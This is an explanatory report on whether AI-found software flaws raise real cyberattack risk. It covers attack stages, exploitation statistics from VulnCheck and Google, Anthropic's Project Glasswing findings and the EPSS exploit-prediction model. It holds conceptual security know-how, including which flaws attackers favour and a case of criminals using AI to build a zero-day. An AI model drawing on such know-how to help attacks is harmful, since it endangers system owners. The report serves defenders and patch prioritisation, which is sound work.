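# From AI-discovered software flaws to real-world harm: what limits cyberattacks, and which limits AI can remove

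## What has to happen between finding a flaw and causing harm?

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter, steal from or disrupt computer systems without their owners' permission. Many attacks start from a vulnerability, or flaw, which is a mistake in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. Finding these flaws used to take experts weeks or months, but AI systems now find them in large numbers and at little cost. A flaw causes harm only if someone turns it into a working attack, reaches a target with it, escapes notice and then takes or destroys something. How much danger AI adds depends on which of these steps held attackers back before and which ones AI makes easier.

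Finding a flaw, at least, no longer always takes an expert. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how Greg Otto, a reporter at the news site CyberScoop with no coding experience, found a real flaw in October 2026 after six hours of work with two free AI models. The flaw was in WPIDE, an add-on ("plugin") for the website software WordPress that more than 40,000 sites use. Patchstack, a firm that handles reports of WordPress flaws, validated the find within 24 hours. Otto's technical report, *WPIDE ≤ 3.6.4 — CSRF Nonce Bypass Leading to Unauthenticated RCE (CVE-2026-124251)* (2026), rates its severity at 8.8 out of 10. The flaw remained because the plugin's makers had not fully fixed one published in July.

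Suppose Otto had meant harm and told nobody about the flaw. He would have had a demonstration that it worked on a test copy, but he would not have known which of the 40,000 sites held anything worth stealing. The flaw works only if the attacker tricks a logged-in administrator, so he would have had to trick one at every site he wanted. That would have given him control of a website, but not necessarily of a company's network or bank account. He would also have had to do all this without the site's owner noticing or the police finding him. The severity score of 8.8 covers almost none of this, because it rates what the flaw permits rather than what an attacker would gain.

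### Flaws, exploits and evidence of attack

An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. Researchers often write a harmless one, called a "proof of concept", to convince the software's maker that the problem is real. A CVE is a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities; the flaw Otto found is CVE-2026-124251. An entry shows that a flaw exists, but not whether anyone has used it in an attack.

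Whether a flaw leads to harm depends partly on timing. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before a fix exists. An n-day is a flaw already disclosed, usually with a fix, but still present on some systems because their owners have not installed it. WPIDE's makers released their fix on 8 November 2026, nine days after Otto reported the problem, and from then on the flaw was an n-day on every site still running an old version. Attackers can exploit n-days quickly. *Critical WordPress Vulnerability Exploited Immediately After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026) reported attacks on a different WordPress flaw within hours of the flaw's disclosure in September 2026.

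A known exploited vulnerability (KEV) is a CVE with evidence of use in real attacks. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps one list of these, and the firm VulnCheck keeps another under different rules. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for its list: the flaw has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence of exploitation, and the affected organisation can take a clear action to deal with it. CISA distinguishes "exploitable" from "exploited", so it does not count scanning the internet for vulnerable machines, a researcher's test or a published proof of concept as exploitation. Otto's own tests would therefore not put his flaw on the list. A failed attack does count, even one against a honeypot, a decoy machine that defenders set up to attract intruders. A KEV entry is therefore evidence that somebody tried to exploit the flaw, but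 not that the attempt caused any harm.

### The steps of an attack and their two common names

Getting from a software flaw to real-world harm takes roughly seven steps. An attacker, or someone the attacker buys from, discovers a flaw. The attacker then weaponises it, turning knowledge of the flaw into an exploit that works reliably on real targets. Next, the attacker chooses a target and gets into its systems, a step called initial access. The first machine is often of little value, so the attacker moves on to others in the same network, which is called lateral movement. The attacker has to stay undetected throughout. Finally, the attacker causes harm through theft, extortion or disruption.

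Security specialists have two standard vocabularies for these steps. The older is the kill chain, a military targeting term that *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) applied to computer intrusions at the defence company Lockheed Martin. It has seven phases in a fixed order: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. It is called a chain because an intruder has to complete every phase, so a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them.

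The other vocabulary is ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the US non-profit MITRE maintains from observed attacks. MITRE groups this behaviour into tactics, which are the attacker's goals ("The adversary is trying to steal data"), and lists the techniques that serve each one. MITRE's October 2026 *Updates* lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for business networks. The same release added techniques that involve AI and a record of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. ATT&CK does not assume that an attacker uses every tactic or follows a set order, so it is better than the kill chain for recording what intruders did but worse for working out what would have stopped them.

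The two match up only loosely:

| Step | Kill chain phase | ATT&CK tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery of a flaw | None | Resource Development |
| Weaponisation | Weaponization | Resource Development |
| Choice of target | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance |
| Initial access | Delivery, exploitation | Initial Access, Execution |
| Movement inside the network | Installation, command and control, part of actions on objectives | Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Credential Access, Discovery, Lateral Movement, Command and Control |
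| Staying undetected | None | Stealth, Defense Impairment |
| Effect | Actions on objectives | Collection, Exfiltration, Impact |

Two terms in the table can mislead. "Discovery" in ATT&CK means learning one's way around a network after breaking in, not finding flaws. "Weaponization" in the kill chain means combining an exploit with remote-control software into something an attacker can send, but the broader sense, making an exploit reliable, is the one that matters for AI. The kill chain also has no phase for staying hidden, because its inventors treated detection as possible at any phase. By contrast, MITRE's April 2026 *Updates* split the old Defense Evasion tactic into two, one for hiding from defenders and one for breaking their tools.

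### Five limits on attackers

If discovery becomes cheap, four other things may still hold an attacker back, and a fifth comes after them.

Access means being able to reach the vulnerable software. If only a company's own staff can reach a program, an outsider can't exploit a flaw in it without first finding another way in. Targeting means working out which organisations run the vulnerable software and which of those are worth attacking. Reliability of weaponisation is whether an exploit that worked once in a test also works on strangers' machines, which have different versions, settings and defences. Operational security is the attacker's ability to avoid detection, disruption, identification and arrest, both during the intrusion and in the months afterwards, when investigators trace payments and servers.

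The fifth limit is the need to turn access into money or damage. An intruder who has succeeded at everything else can still fail here. Someone who steals customer records needs a buyer or a victim who will pay, and a saboteur needs to know how the machinery works.

The bottleneck among these steps, the one that limits how many attacks succeed, differs from flaw to flaw. WPIDE's flaw needed an administrator's unwitting help, so access would have been hard. The WordPress flaw in Arghire's report let an attacker with no account run code on a site remotely. Access is almost no obstacle on sites that have not installed the fix, so the attacker mostly has to decide which sites are worth taking over.

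### What one easier step can change

Even if AI made finding flaws certain, the other steps of an attack could still be bottlenecks. Suppose an attacker has to find a flaw, build a dependable exploit, get into a system worth attacking, stay unnoticed for long enough, and profit. If each step has a 50% chance of success once the steps before it have succeeded, the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 3.1%. Making discovery certain raises that to 6.3%, which is the most that better discovery can achieve in this example.

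If the required steps have probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, the attack succeeds with probability p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. Improving a step that works with probability p can therefore multiply the attack's chance of success by at most 1/p, whatever the other probabilities are. That limit is about 1.11 for a step that already works 90% of the time and 10 for a step that works 10% of the time.

Making discovery certain could raise the chance of a successful attack by much more than a factor of two. That factor comes from the assumed 50% chance of finding a flaw, and a beginner's chance before AI was surely far lower. If someone like Otto had one chance in a thousand of finding a serious flaw unaided, certain discovery would multiply his chance of a successful attack by a thousand. His original chance was very close to zero, though, and the four remaining steps still limit the result. If he has a 50% chance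 at each of them, his overall chance can't exceed 6.3%. If he has a 10% chance at each, which may be closer to the truth for a beginner, it can't exceed one in ten thousand.

The product also assumes that every step is required, but attackers often don't need to discover a flaw because they can get in another way, such as with a stolen password. When there are other ways in, improving any one of them matters less. Suppose a flaw would let an attacker in 50% of the time and a stolen password would independently work 40% of the time. At least one would then work 70% of the time. Making the flaw work every time would raise the attacker's chance of getting in from 70% to 100%, a 1.4-fold increase, whereas it would double that chance if the flaw were the only way in.

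However, AI could improve an attacker's odds at more than one step. Raising two steps from a 50% chance of success to certainty makes the whole attack four times as likely to succeed, and raising three makes it eight times as likely. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that this is the main thing to watch. They say the expense of vulnerability research, exploit development and elaborate deception has kept complex attacks in the hands of well-resourced groups, and that AI could cut the cost of all three. Their examples of real misuse by attackers cover the kill chain from reconnaissance to actions on objectives, although many are routine, such as research on published flaws or help with a script. The examples don't measure how much easier AI made each step.

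### When cheap discovery means more attempts

The 1/p bound applies to a single attempt, but harm also depends on the number of attempts. Making flaws easier to find can increase that number, and the bound doesn't limit it. At a 3.1% success rate, a hundred attempts produce about three successes and a thousand produce about 31, even though no step has become more likely to succeed. An attacker with a single target has an even chance of getting through at least once in 22 independent attempts at that rate.

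How much the number of attempts rises depends on the other costs of an attempt. If discovery accounts for half the cost, making it free doubles the number of attempts a given budget can buy. If it accounts for 90%, the same budget buys ten times as many. The remaining costs set a ceiling like the earlier one, but in terms of money rather than probability.

For some flaws, discovery has been most of the cost. In July 2026 researchers used an off-the-shelf OpenAI model to find and combine flaws in the core of WordPress. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* compared the ten hours this took with the price of up to $500,000 that exploit brokers, firms that buy and resell such finds, reportedly offer for a WordPress zero-day of this kind. Attacks followed within days. *Hackers are mass-exploiting two WordPress vulnerabilities* (Constantin, 2026) described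 a mass campaign against flaws that already had fixes, with millions of sites possibly exposed. AI had helped with both discovery and weaponisation, and one exploit worked on every site that had not yet updated. The number of attempted attacks can therefore grow because more flaws are found or because the same flaw is used against more targets, and cheap discovery is directly responsible only for the first.

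Repeated attempts are not really independent. Hutchins and colleagues describe one group's three attempts on the same organisation over seven months. In December the intruders had a zero-day that the defenders knew nothing about, but the defenders blocked its delivery. In March the intruders used the same exploit with new packaging and a new delivery route, which got past the earlier defences, but by then the defenders had learned of the exploit. By June there were defences at most phases of the attack. Hutchins and colleagues conclude that an exploit is "but one change in a broader process", and that an intruder who repeats anything else gives the defender a chance to recognise it. This applies to a watchful organisation that the same intruder attacks repeatedly, but much less to 40,000 small websites, most of which nobody is watching.

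### Who finds the flaw

So far the finder has been an attacker, but Otto was not one. When a defender finds a flaw and reports it, the maker can write a fix, which also takes the flaw away from any attacker who had already found it and kept quiet, but when an attacker finds it, no fix follows until somebody notices the attacks. The same AI model can therefore lower or raise the number of usable flaws, depending on who runs it and what they do next.

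A flaw found by defenders still carries risk, because publishing a fix shows attackers where to look. In *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster*, Booth (2026) recounts how researchers raced in October to patch a major flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, while details leaked and attempted attacks surged. The WordPress attacks in July followed the same course. In both cases, the defenders' discovery turned a possible zero-day into an n-day. This helps anyone who updates in time, but it may leave everyone else worse off than if nobody had found the flaw, since attackers who would never have discovered it can now read about it.

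US policy has begun to reflect this. In June 2026, CISA (2026) issued a directive that tells federal agencies to fix the riskiest flaws fast and lets them put off the others. It also warned that AI may further shorten the time between a fix's release and the first attacks. An agency has to consider whether the affected system is exposed, whether the flaw is on the KEV list, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control a successful attack would give them, but not how hard the flaw was to find.

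## How many flaws are ever used in attacks, and does it matter if AI found them?

Attackers use only a small fraction of the flaws in the public CVE catalogue. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 495 flaws, of any age, that his firm, VulnCheck, added to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) between January and June 2026. That equals 1.4% of the number of CVEs published in the same six months, which implies about 35,000 new entries. The ratio was 2.7% in the second half of 2023.

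The share of published flaws known to be exploited has fallen because the number published is growing faster than the number exploited. Compared with the previous six months, published CVEs rose by 45% and newly exploited ones by 10%. Someone who patches only known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs) therefore had more work in 2026 than before. About 200 CVEs had evidence of attacks within 31 days of publication, similar to 2024 (196) and 2025 (194).

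Garrity warns that it's too early to say whether exploitation will catch up, because attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its publication. The full version of the study, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), breaks down the delay for the 495 flaws:

| Time from CVE publication to first evidence of attack | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None (attack on or before publication day) | 116 | 23.4% |
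| 1 to 31 days | 75 | 15.2% |
| 32 to 365 days | 156 | 31.5% |
| 1 to 2 years | 56 | 11.3% |
| 2 to 4 years | 37 | 7.5% |
| More than 4 years | 55 | 11.1% |

The median delay was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Attackers may have become faster, but the median covers only flaws that reached the list, and it shifts with the mix of old and new flaws. If a monitoring firm noticed a batch of attacks on ten-year-old routers, the median would rise even if no attacker had slowed down. The share of KEVs that attackers were already using by publication day fell from 28.9% in 2025 to 23.4%, which points towards slower attacks.

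### Are AI's finds more attractive to attackers?

To see whether attackers favour flaws that AI found, Garrity merged his own list of CVEs credited to the AI company Anthropic with a list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, which also tracks AI-assisted discovery. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws on the merged list, or 1.3%, including flaws in Microsoft Windows, the Linux kernel and the publishing platform Ghost. With so few cases, the approximate 95% interval runs from 0.8% to 2.2%. The 1.3% rate is close to the 1.4% for all flaws, so Garrity concludes that there is no sign in the data that AI-found flaws are inherently more likely to be exploited.

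However, the two percentages measure different things. The 1.3% is the share of a fixed group of flaws that attackers have exploited so far. The 1.4% divides newly exploited flaws of every age by newly published ones, and 148 of the 495 exploited flaws were more than a year old. A fairer comparison is the share of the 35,000 CVEs published in the first half of 2026 that attackers had exploited by the end of June. About 200 had evidence of attacks within a month of publication. At most 156 more were exploited later, and that count includes some flaws published in 2025. The share is therefore between roughly 0.6% and 1%, which suggests that attackers exploited the AI-found flaws somewhat more often than other recent ones.

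That difference could be chance, since 1% lies within the interval. It could also come from what researchers choose to examine. Researchers have good reason to use AI on Windows and the Linux kernel, which also interest attackers, whereas the whole catalogue includes a lot of obscure software. The data do rule out a very large effect. If attackers used AI-found flaws ten times as often as others, Garrity would have found about 60 to 150 cases instead of 14.

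He was also looking at an early stage. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) pointed out that none of the big AI bug-hunting programmes ran for the whole half-year. Anthropic's Project Glasswing began in April, and Microsoft's MDASH and OpenAI's Daybreak followed in May. Microsoft's monthly security update covered 206 flaws in June, a record at the time, and 622 in July, after the study's cut-off.

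### What happened to Project Glasswing's findings

Project Glasswing gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model to organisations that maintain important software, starting with about 50. Anthropic also runs the model on open-source projects itself, and by May those scans had produced 23,019 suspected flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In July, Garrity found that Anthropic's public ledger had 1,611 entries, that 126 of the findings had become published CVEs, and that attackers had exploited one, the flaw in Ghost.

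Most of the 23,019 suspected flaws had not been checked, so this does not show that only one was dangerous. Anthropic says that finding flaws has become easy and that the limit is now how fast people can check and fix them. Outside security firms reproduce a suspected flaw and judge its severity before a report goes to the project's maintainers, the people (often volunteers) who look after the code. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. Others fix flaws without announcing them, so those flaws are missing from CVE counts. Anthropic also normally keeps details secret for up to 90 days, or for about 45 days after a fix, so it calls published flaws a "lagging indicator" of what its models can find.

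The earlier figures below come from Garrity's July study and from a May copy of Anthropic's dashboard, which Coopersmith (2026) posted to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November figures come from Anthropic's current dashboard (2026) and from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

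| Stage | May to July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Entries in the public ledger | 1,611 | 7,349 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, by Anthropic's count | 97 | 629 |
| CVEs that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic | 126 | 442 |
| Exploited, by VulnCheck's count | 1 | 2 |

The last two rows are weak evidence against Anthropic's warnings. VulnCheck cites them because two out of 442 is only 0.45%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 1.6%, which includes the rate for flaws in general. Most of the 442 CVEs also appeared after July.

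VulnCheck and Anthropic also differ on how many flaws have been fixed. VulnCheck counts 217, using only the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, while Anthropic's dashboard gives 629. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had already found a similar mismatch in September (202 against 421) and could not reconcile the numbers.

It is harder to tell how many of the unchecked findings are real. Anthropic's reviewers confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 they examined, but they count a bug as confirmed even if someone had already reported it, or if the maintainer won't fix it because attackers can't normally reach the code. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, reviewed 34 of Anthropic's reports and decided that 19 described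 no vulnerability. He confirmed six as low severity. Claude also tends to rate flaws as more severe than maintainers do. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

So the danger is smaller than the 37,966 findings suggest, but it may be greater than the two known attacks indicate. By November, nearly 33,000 of the findings had not reached any maintainer. The real flaws among them have no fix unless someone else has also found them, which is happening more often. Garrity's September check found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Between then and November, the number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from two to about 1,670, although some may be repeat findings by Anthropic's own models.

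Anthropic has since shortened its 90-day disclosure window because different models now find the same bugs more often. Under *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), the window will be 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027. Maintainers also get 30 more days to deal with serious flaws that are already overdue, after which Anthropic will publish them. Many more Glasswing flaws should therefore become public early in 2027, giving VulnCheck more cases for its comparison.

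### Google's figures point the other way

*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), by Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), Google's team for tracking attackers, is less reassuring. It concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, gives the main numbers. Monthly disclosures doubled from 5,045 in January to 10,477 in July. Attackers exploited an average of 10.5 flaws a month in 2025 and 18 a month from January to August 2026. Zero-days rose only from eight to 11 a month.

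Subtracting the zero-days leaves the n-days, which rose from about 2.5 a month to about seven, so most of the growth was in flaws that already had fixes. GTIG suggests that attackers may be using AI to turn patches and published proofs of concept into exploits. A simpler explanation is that attackers using their old methods had more high-risk flaws to choose from, and so probably exploited more of them. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that disclosures of flaws GTIG rates as high-risk rose from 131 in January to 350 in August.

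The rise in zero-days is small compared with this, but not by historical standards. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. At 11 a month, 2026 would end with about 130, well above the 2023 record. But GTIG counted 22 in August alone. Without August, the average is between nine and ten a month, not far from the 2025 level, and one unusual month isn't enough to tell whether attackers have become better at finding new flaws.

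If AI were making zero-days cheap, we would expect criminals to use more of them, because criminals have usually had less money for research than governments. Charrier and colleagues attributed ten zero-days to financially motivated groups in 2023, five in 2024 and nine in 2025. These counts show no trend, so a large jump in 2026 would be some evidence that AI is having this effect.

GTIG judged that 50% of the flaws AI had probably discovered led to remote code execution, compared with 26% of other CVEs. Attackers tend to want such flaws because they can use them to run their own programs on a machine from elsewhere. GTIG rated 58% of the likely AI-found flaws as medium-risk and 39% as low-risk, against 28% and 69% for the others. In both groups, only about 3% received the higher ratings, where GTIG expects an exploit to work reliably and on a wide scale.

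GTIG attributes much of the difference to the people running the AI, who aim it at critical systems instead of scanning everything. It describes confirmed attacks on AI-found flaws, such as one in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, as an early indicator and not yet an established trend. GTIG and VulnCheck largely agree on this point.

### Why Google counts so many fewer exploited flaws

VulnCheck's 495 flaws in six months come to about 82 a month, more than four times GTIG's 18. Much of the gap comes from the age of the flaws. GTIG counted 141 from January to August, which *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026) describes as flaws both disclosed and exploited within those eight months. VulnCheck also includes older flaws, so one from 2019 that attackers first used in March 2026 would be on its list but not in GTIG's count. Excluding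 flaws more than a year old lowers VulnCheck's figure to 58 a month. Excluding all flaws that took more than a month to reach the list lowers it to 32, which is still well above GTIG's 18.

The rest of the gap probably comes from the sources of the evidence. Seventy-nine organisations were each the first to report an attack on at least one of VulnCheck's 495 flaws. Patchstack, the WordPress specialist that validated Otto's find, was first for 70 of the flaws, and Wordfence, another WordPress security firm, was first for 20. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) puts 163 of the 495 in content management systems, which run websites. GTIG bases its zero-day counts on its own investigations and public reports it considers reliable. If it does the same here, it may well leave out many attacks on small website plugins.

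This might also explain why VulnCheck found early exploitation flat in the first half of 2026 while GTIG's monthly average rose by 71%. Attacks on small plugins could have stayed level while attacks on business software increased. VulnCheck's count also stopped before July and August, when disclosures were highest. Other trackers don't resolve the difference. Recorded Future's *August 2026 CVE Landscape* (2026) lists 73 flaws as urgent to fix in August, 14% fewer than in July, although GTIG counted 22 zero-days that month.

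### What the counts leave out

The most predictable distortion comes from counting early. About 60% of VulnCheck's 495 flaws reached the list more than a month after publication, so many of the AI-found flaws that attackers will eventually use were probably still unexploited in June. If AI-found flaws follow the same schedule as others, the count of 14 could roughly double even if attackers' behavior doesn't change.

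Another is that defenders found nearly all the flaws on the AI lists. The public entry for such a flaw normally appears once there is a fix, so attackers start late. AI-credited flaws should therefore rarely be among the 116 that attackers were already using by publication day. Leaving those 116 out of the earlier comparison lowers the rate for other recent flaws from 0.6–1% to about 0.2–0.7%. The AI-credited rate of 1.3% is then at least about twice as high, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The choice of popular software as a target still could. Even so, the comparison is weaker evidence than it first seemed that attackers treat AI's finds like any others.

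Missing credits have the opposite effect, hiding any difference between the two groups. GTIG says public data undercount AI's discoveries, and the 1,061 credited flaws are only about 3% of the number of CVEs published in that half-year. If AI had actually found 30%, most AI-found flaws would be in the group Garrity treats as ordinary, and the two groups would look alike even if attackers strongly preferred the flaws AI found.

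Nobody sees all the attacks, either. VulnCheck runs honeypots, or decoy systems, and in the first half of 2026 it saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws against them. CISA's stricter list included only 12 of those 61. Honeypots can detect attacks that sweep the whole internet, but they are unlikely to detect a spy who uses an exploit once, against one ministry. Charrier and colleagues warn that routers and security appliances usually lack the monitoring software that would reveal an intruder. They also suspect that browser zero-days fell to under 10% of the 2025 total partly because attackers have become better at hiding. The counts are therefore probably least complete for careful attackers with private exploits, who also have the most to gain from finding flaws that nobody else knows about.

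The number of published CVEs is also an imperfect measure of how many flaws people find. The research group Epoch AI cautions that it leaves out flaws that have been found but not disclosed, and that its recent rise may have causes besides easier discovery. One such cause can be a change in which flaws get CVE numbers. Garrity links a jump in exploited CVEs from 2024 onwards to three WordPress security firms that began giving CVE numbers to many more plugin flaws. Attackers may already have been using such flaws, but without CVE numbers they weren't counted.

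A count of flaws also gives each of the two flaws used in July's mass WordPress campaign the same weight as a flaw that someone tried once, unsuccessfully, on a decoy.

### What the 1.3% can show about attackers' own use of AI

Garrity's rate measures only how often anyone detects an attack on a flaw in the weeks or months after defenders find it with AI and publish it. So far, that has happened with about one flaw in 75, which is good evidence against the fear that attackers would quickly turn most of these flaws into attacks. The rate also fits Garrity's view that AI currently helps defenders more than attackers, but it doesn't establish this because it doesn't measure how much AI helps attackers.

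The 1.3% rate doesn't measure how much attackers use AI. At least 481 of the 495 flaws are not among the 14 exploited flaws credited to AI. Attackers could have used AI to find or exploit all of those 481 or none of them, and the rate would be the same. An attacker who discovers a flaw has no reason to publish it or credit the model that helped. Such a flaw usually becomes public when a defender notices the attack, and the defender or the software's maker then gets the credit.

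In May 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported GTIG's finding that a criminal group had used AI to develop a working zero-day exploit for a popular open-source administration tool. This was the first confirmed case. The group planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but its own mistakes probably interfered, and Google told the software's maker, which issued a patch. The flaw would probably be missing from a list of AI-credited discoveries, and it might also be missing from a list of exploited flaws if the attacks never began.

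Investigations of real incidents address the question more directly. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the security firm Rapid7 saw AI used in 8% of the incidents it tracked between July and September. That is probably an undercount, because an attacker can use a model without leaving any trace of it on the victim's machines. In the May case, GTIG recognised that AI was involved partly because the exploit's code contained a severity score the model had made up, and a more careful group would have deleted that score.

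## What do exploit-prediction models reveal about attackers' choices?

Attackers use few of the published flaws, so their choices can show what makes an attack worth the effort. The main public attempt to learn from those choices is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a statistical model that estimates each day how likely each CVE is to be exploited in the next 30 days. The firm Empirical Security computes the scores, and FIRST, an international association of security response teams, publishes them for free. CSO Online's *Anthropic bets on EPSS for the coming bug surge* (2026) reports that Anthropic has advised security teams to patch the flaws on CISA's KEV list first, then everything above a chosen EPSS score. That advice works only if attackers who use AI choose flaws much as earlier attackers did.

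### From attack records to a probability

EPSS predicts attempts to exploit a flaw, which may fail. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) counts any recorded attempt, even against a machine that doesn't have the flaw. The records come from honeypots and from intrusion-detection systems, which compare network traffic with known attack signatures. For version 3 of the model, four organisations (Fortinet, AlienVault, the Shadowserver Foundation and GreyNoise) supplied 6.4 million records from July 2016 to December 2022. Each pairs a flaw with a day on which somebody tried to exploit it. Together they cover 12,243 flaws, or 6.4% of all published flaws. VulnCheck's 1.4% is lower partly because it covers only six months.

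The researchers then train the model to find what the attacked flaws have in common. Version 3 uses 1,477 variables for each flaw, including the software's maker, the type of mistake, the flaw's age, mentions on Twitter, and whether anyone has published an exploit. The model is a series of decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of those before it. For the final test, Jacobs and colleagues trained the model on data up to October 2022, scored every flaw as it stood on 1 December, and checked the scores against attacks over the next 30 days.

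Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019), in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, studied 25,159 flaws published between June 2016 and June 2018, of which attackers exploited 921 (3.7%) within a year. Their model, the original version of EPSS, has only 16 variables and can be calculated by hand. It starts at −6.18, adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each characteristic of the flaw, and converts the total, z, into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

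The worked example is BlueKeep, a well-known flaw in Microsoft's Remote Desktop. It gets 2.44 for being in a Microsoft product, 0.57 for allowing code execution, 0.23 for being open to remote attack and 2.42 for the ten web pages linked from its CVE entry. A published proof of concept adds 1.50, and an exploit in a ready-made attack toolkit adds 2.00. Subtracting the formula's constant of 6.18 leaves a total of 2.98, which gives a 95% chance of exploitation within a year. The formula gives 73% with the proof of concept alone and 37% without either kind of exploit code.

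Version 2 replaced this formula with machine learning in March 2022 and shortened the forecast from a year to 30 days, because companies tend to plan their patching month by month. Version 3 followed in 2023. Version 4 added evidence from malware and from security software on individual machines in March 2025, according to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*. By then the data showed attempts to exploit about 12,000 flaws every month. That is far more than are published in a month, so most of the activity must involve older flaws. Version 5 came out on 15 June 2026 and scores more than 318,000 CVEs.

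### How well the model predicts

The developers judge EPSS by two measures. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that a company would have patched by following the scores, and efficiency is the share of its patches that went to exploited flaws. Suppose there are 1,000 flaws and attackers use 50 of them in the next 30 days. A company patches the 80 flaws with the highest scores, and attackers use 40 of those. Its coverage is 40 out of 50, or 80%, and its efficiency is 40 out of 80, or 50%. Patching all 1,000 would raise coverage to 100% but cut efficiency to 5%.

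EPSS identifies exploited flaws much better than CVSS, the standard severity score from 0 to 10. In the December 2022 test, a company that patched every flaw with a severity of 7 or more would have covered 82% of the exploited ones, but only by patching 58% of the catalogue. With EPSS, it could have covered the same share by patching 7%. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5 scored 0.633 on a measure of ranking quality, up from 0.514 for version 4 on the same data from May 2026. A perfect model would score 1 and random guessing about 0.025.

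These figures reflect attacks already under way more than attackers' first choices. The model's inputs include whether a flaw is on CISA's KEV list, so it can often predict exploitation simply because attackers who used a flaw last month will probably use it again. Cisco Talos (2026), the security research arm of the network company Cisco, found 32 flaws in its mid-2026 data with a severity of at least 9 and an EPSS score of at least 50%. CISA had already listed 25 of them as exploited.

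The 2019 study comes closer to testing attackers' first choices, because it followed each flaw for a year from publication. Its predictions separated exploited flaws from the rest much less clearly. Half of the flaws that attackers went on to exploit had scores of 5.7% or lower. The median for the others was 0.7%, so the model had found a real pattern, but nobody could have used it to pick out most of the exploited flaws in advance with confidence.

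Even that may be an overestimate. *Compute-Budgeted Exploitability Evidence Graphs for Prospective Vulnerability Triage* (2026) warns that exploit prediction looks better than it is when tests include information that appeared after the prediction was made. The 2019 variables for exploit code record that the code exists, not when it appeared, so some of it may have appeared only after the first attacks. Outsiders can't easily check the later versions because FIRST doesn't share the underlying data, model or source code, as *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out.

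According to a May 2026 press release on Business Wire, the security firm Root Evidence compared about 4,920 known exploited flaws with EPSS scores, severity scores and the availability of exploit code, and concluded that such signals are poor indicators of real attacks. Timing could explain part of the mismatch with EPSS. A flaw can stay on a list of exploited flaws for years after attackers have lost interest, and a low EPSS score for the next 30 days would then be correct.

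### What exploited flaws have in common

The 2019 data give the plainest picture of attackers' preferences:

| Characteristic | Flaws | Exploited within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit in an attack toolkit | 283 | 37.1% |
| Microsoft product | 1,333 | 21.2% |
| Published proof of concept | 2,212 | 16.5% |
| Allows code execution | 7,278 | 7.1% |
| Open to remote attack | 10,681 | 5.4% |
| All flaws | 25,159 | 3.7% |
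| Needs local access | 2,686 | 3.5% |
| Google product | 1,852 | 0.8% |
| Apple product | 877 | 0.8% |

Exploit code was also the most influential group of variables in version 3. The most influential single variable was the number of references in the CVE entry, probably because people write more about flaws that matter. Whether a flaw requires a login also matters. About 70% of all CVEs require no account on the target system, but these made up 88% of the flaws under attack in December 2022. They were therefore about three times as likely to be under attack as flaws that require an account.

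All of this fits an attacker who is trying to save effort. Published code removes much of the work of weaponising a flaw. An exploit for a Microsoft product takes no more effort to reuse than any other, and it works on a very large number of machines. If anyone can reach a flaw from the internet without a password, the attacker doesn't have to get in some other way first.

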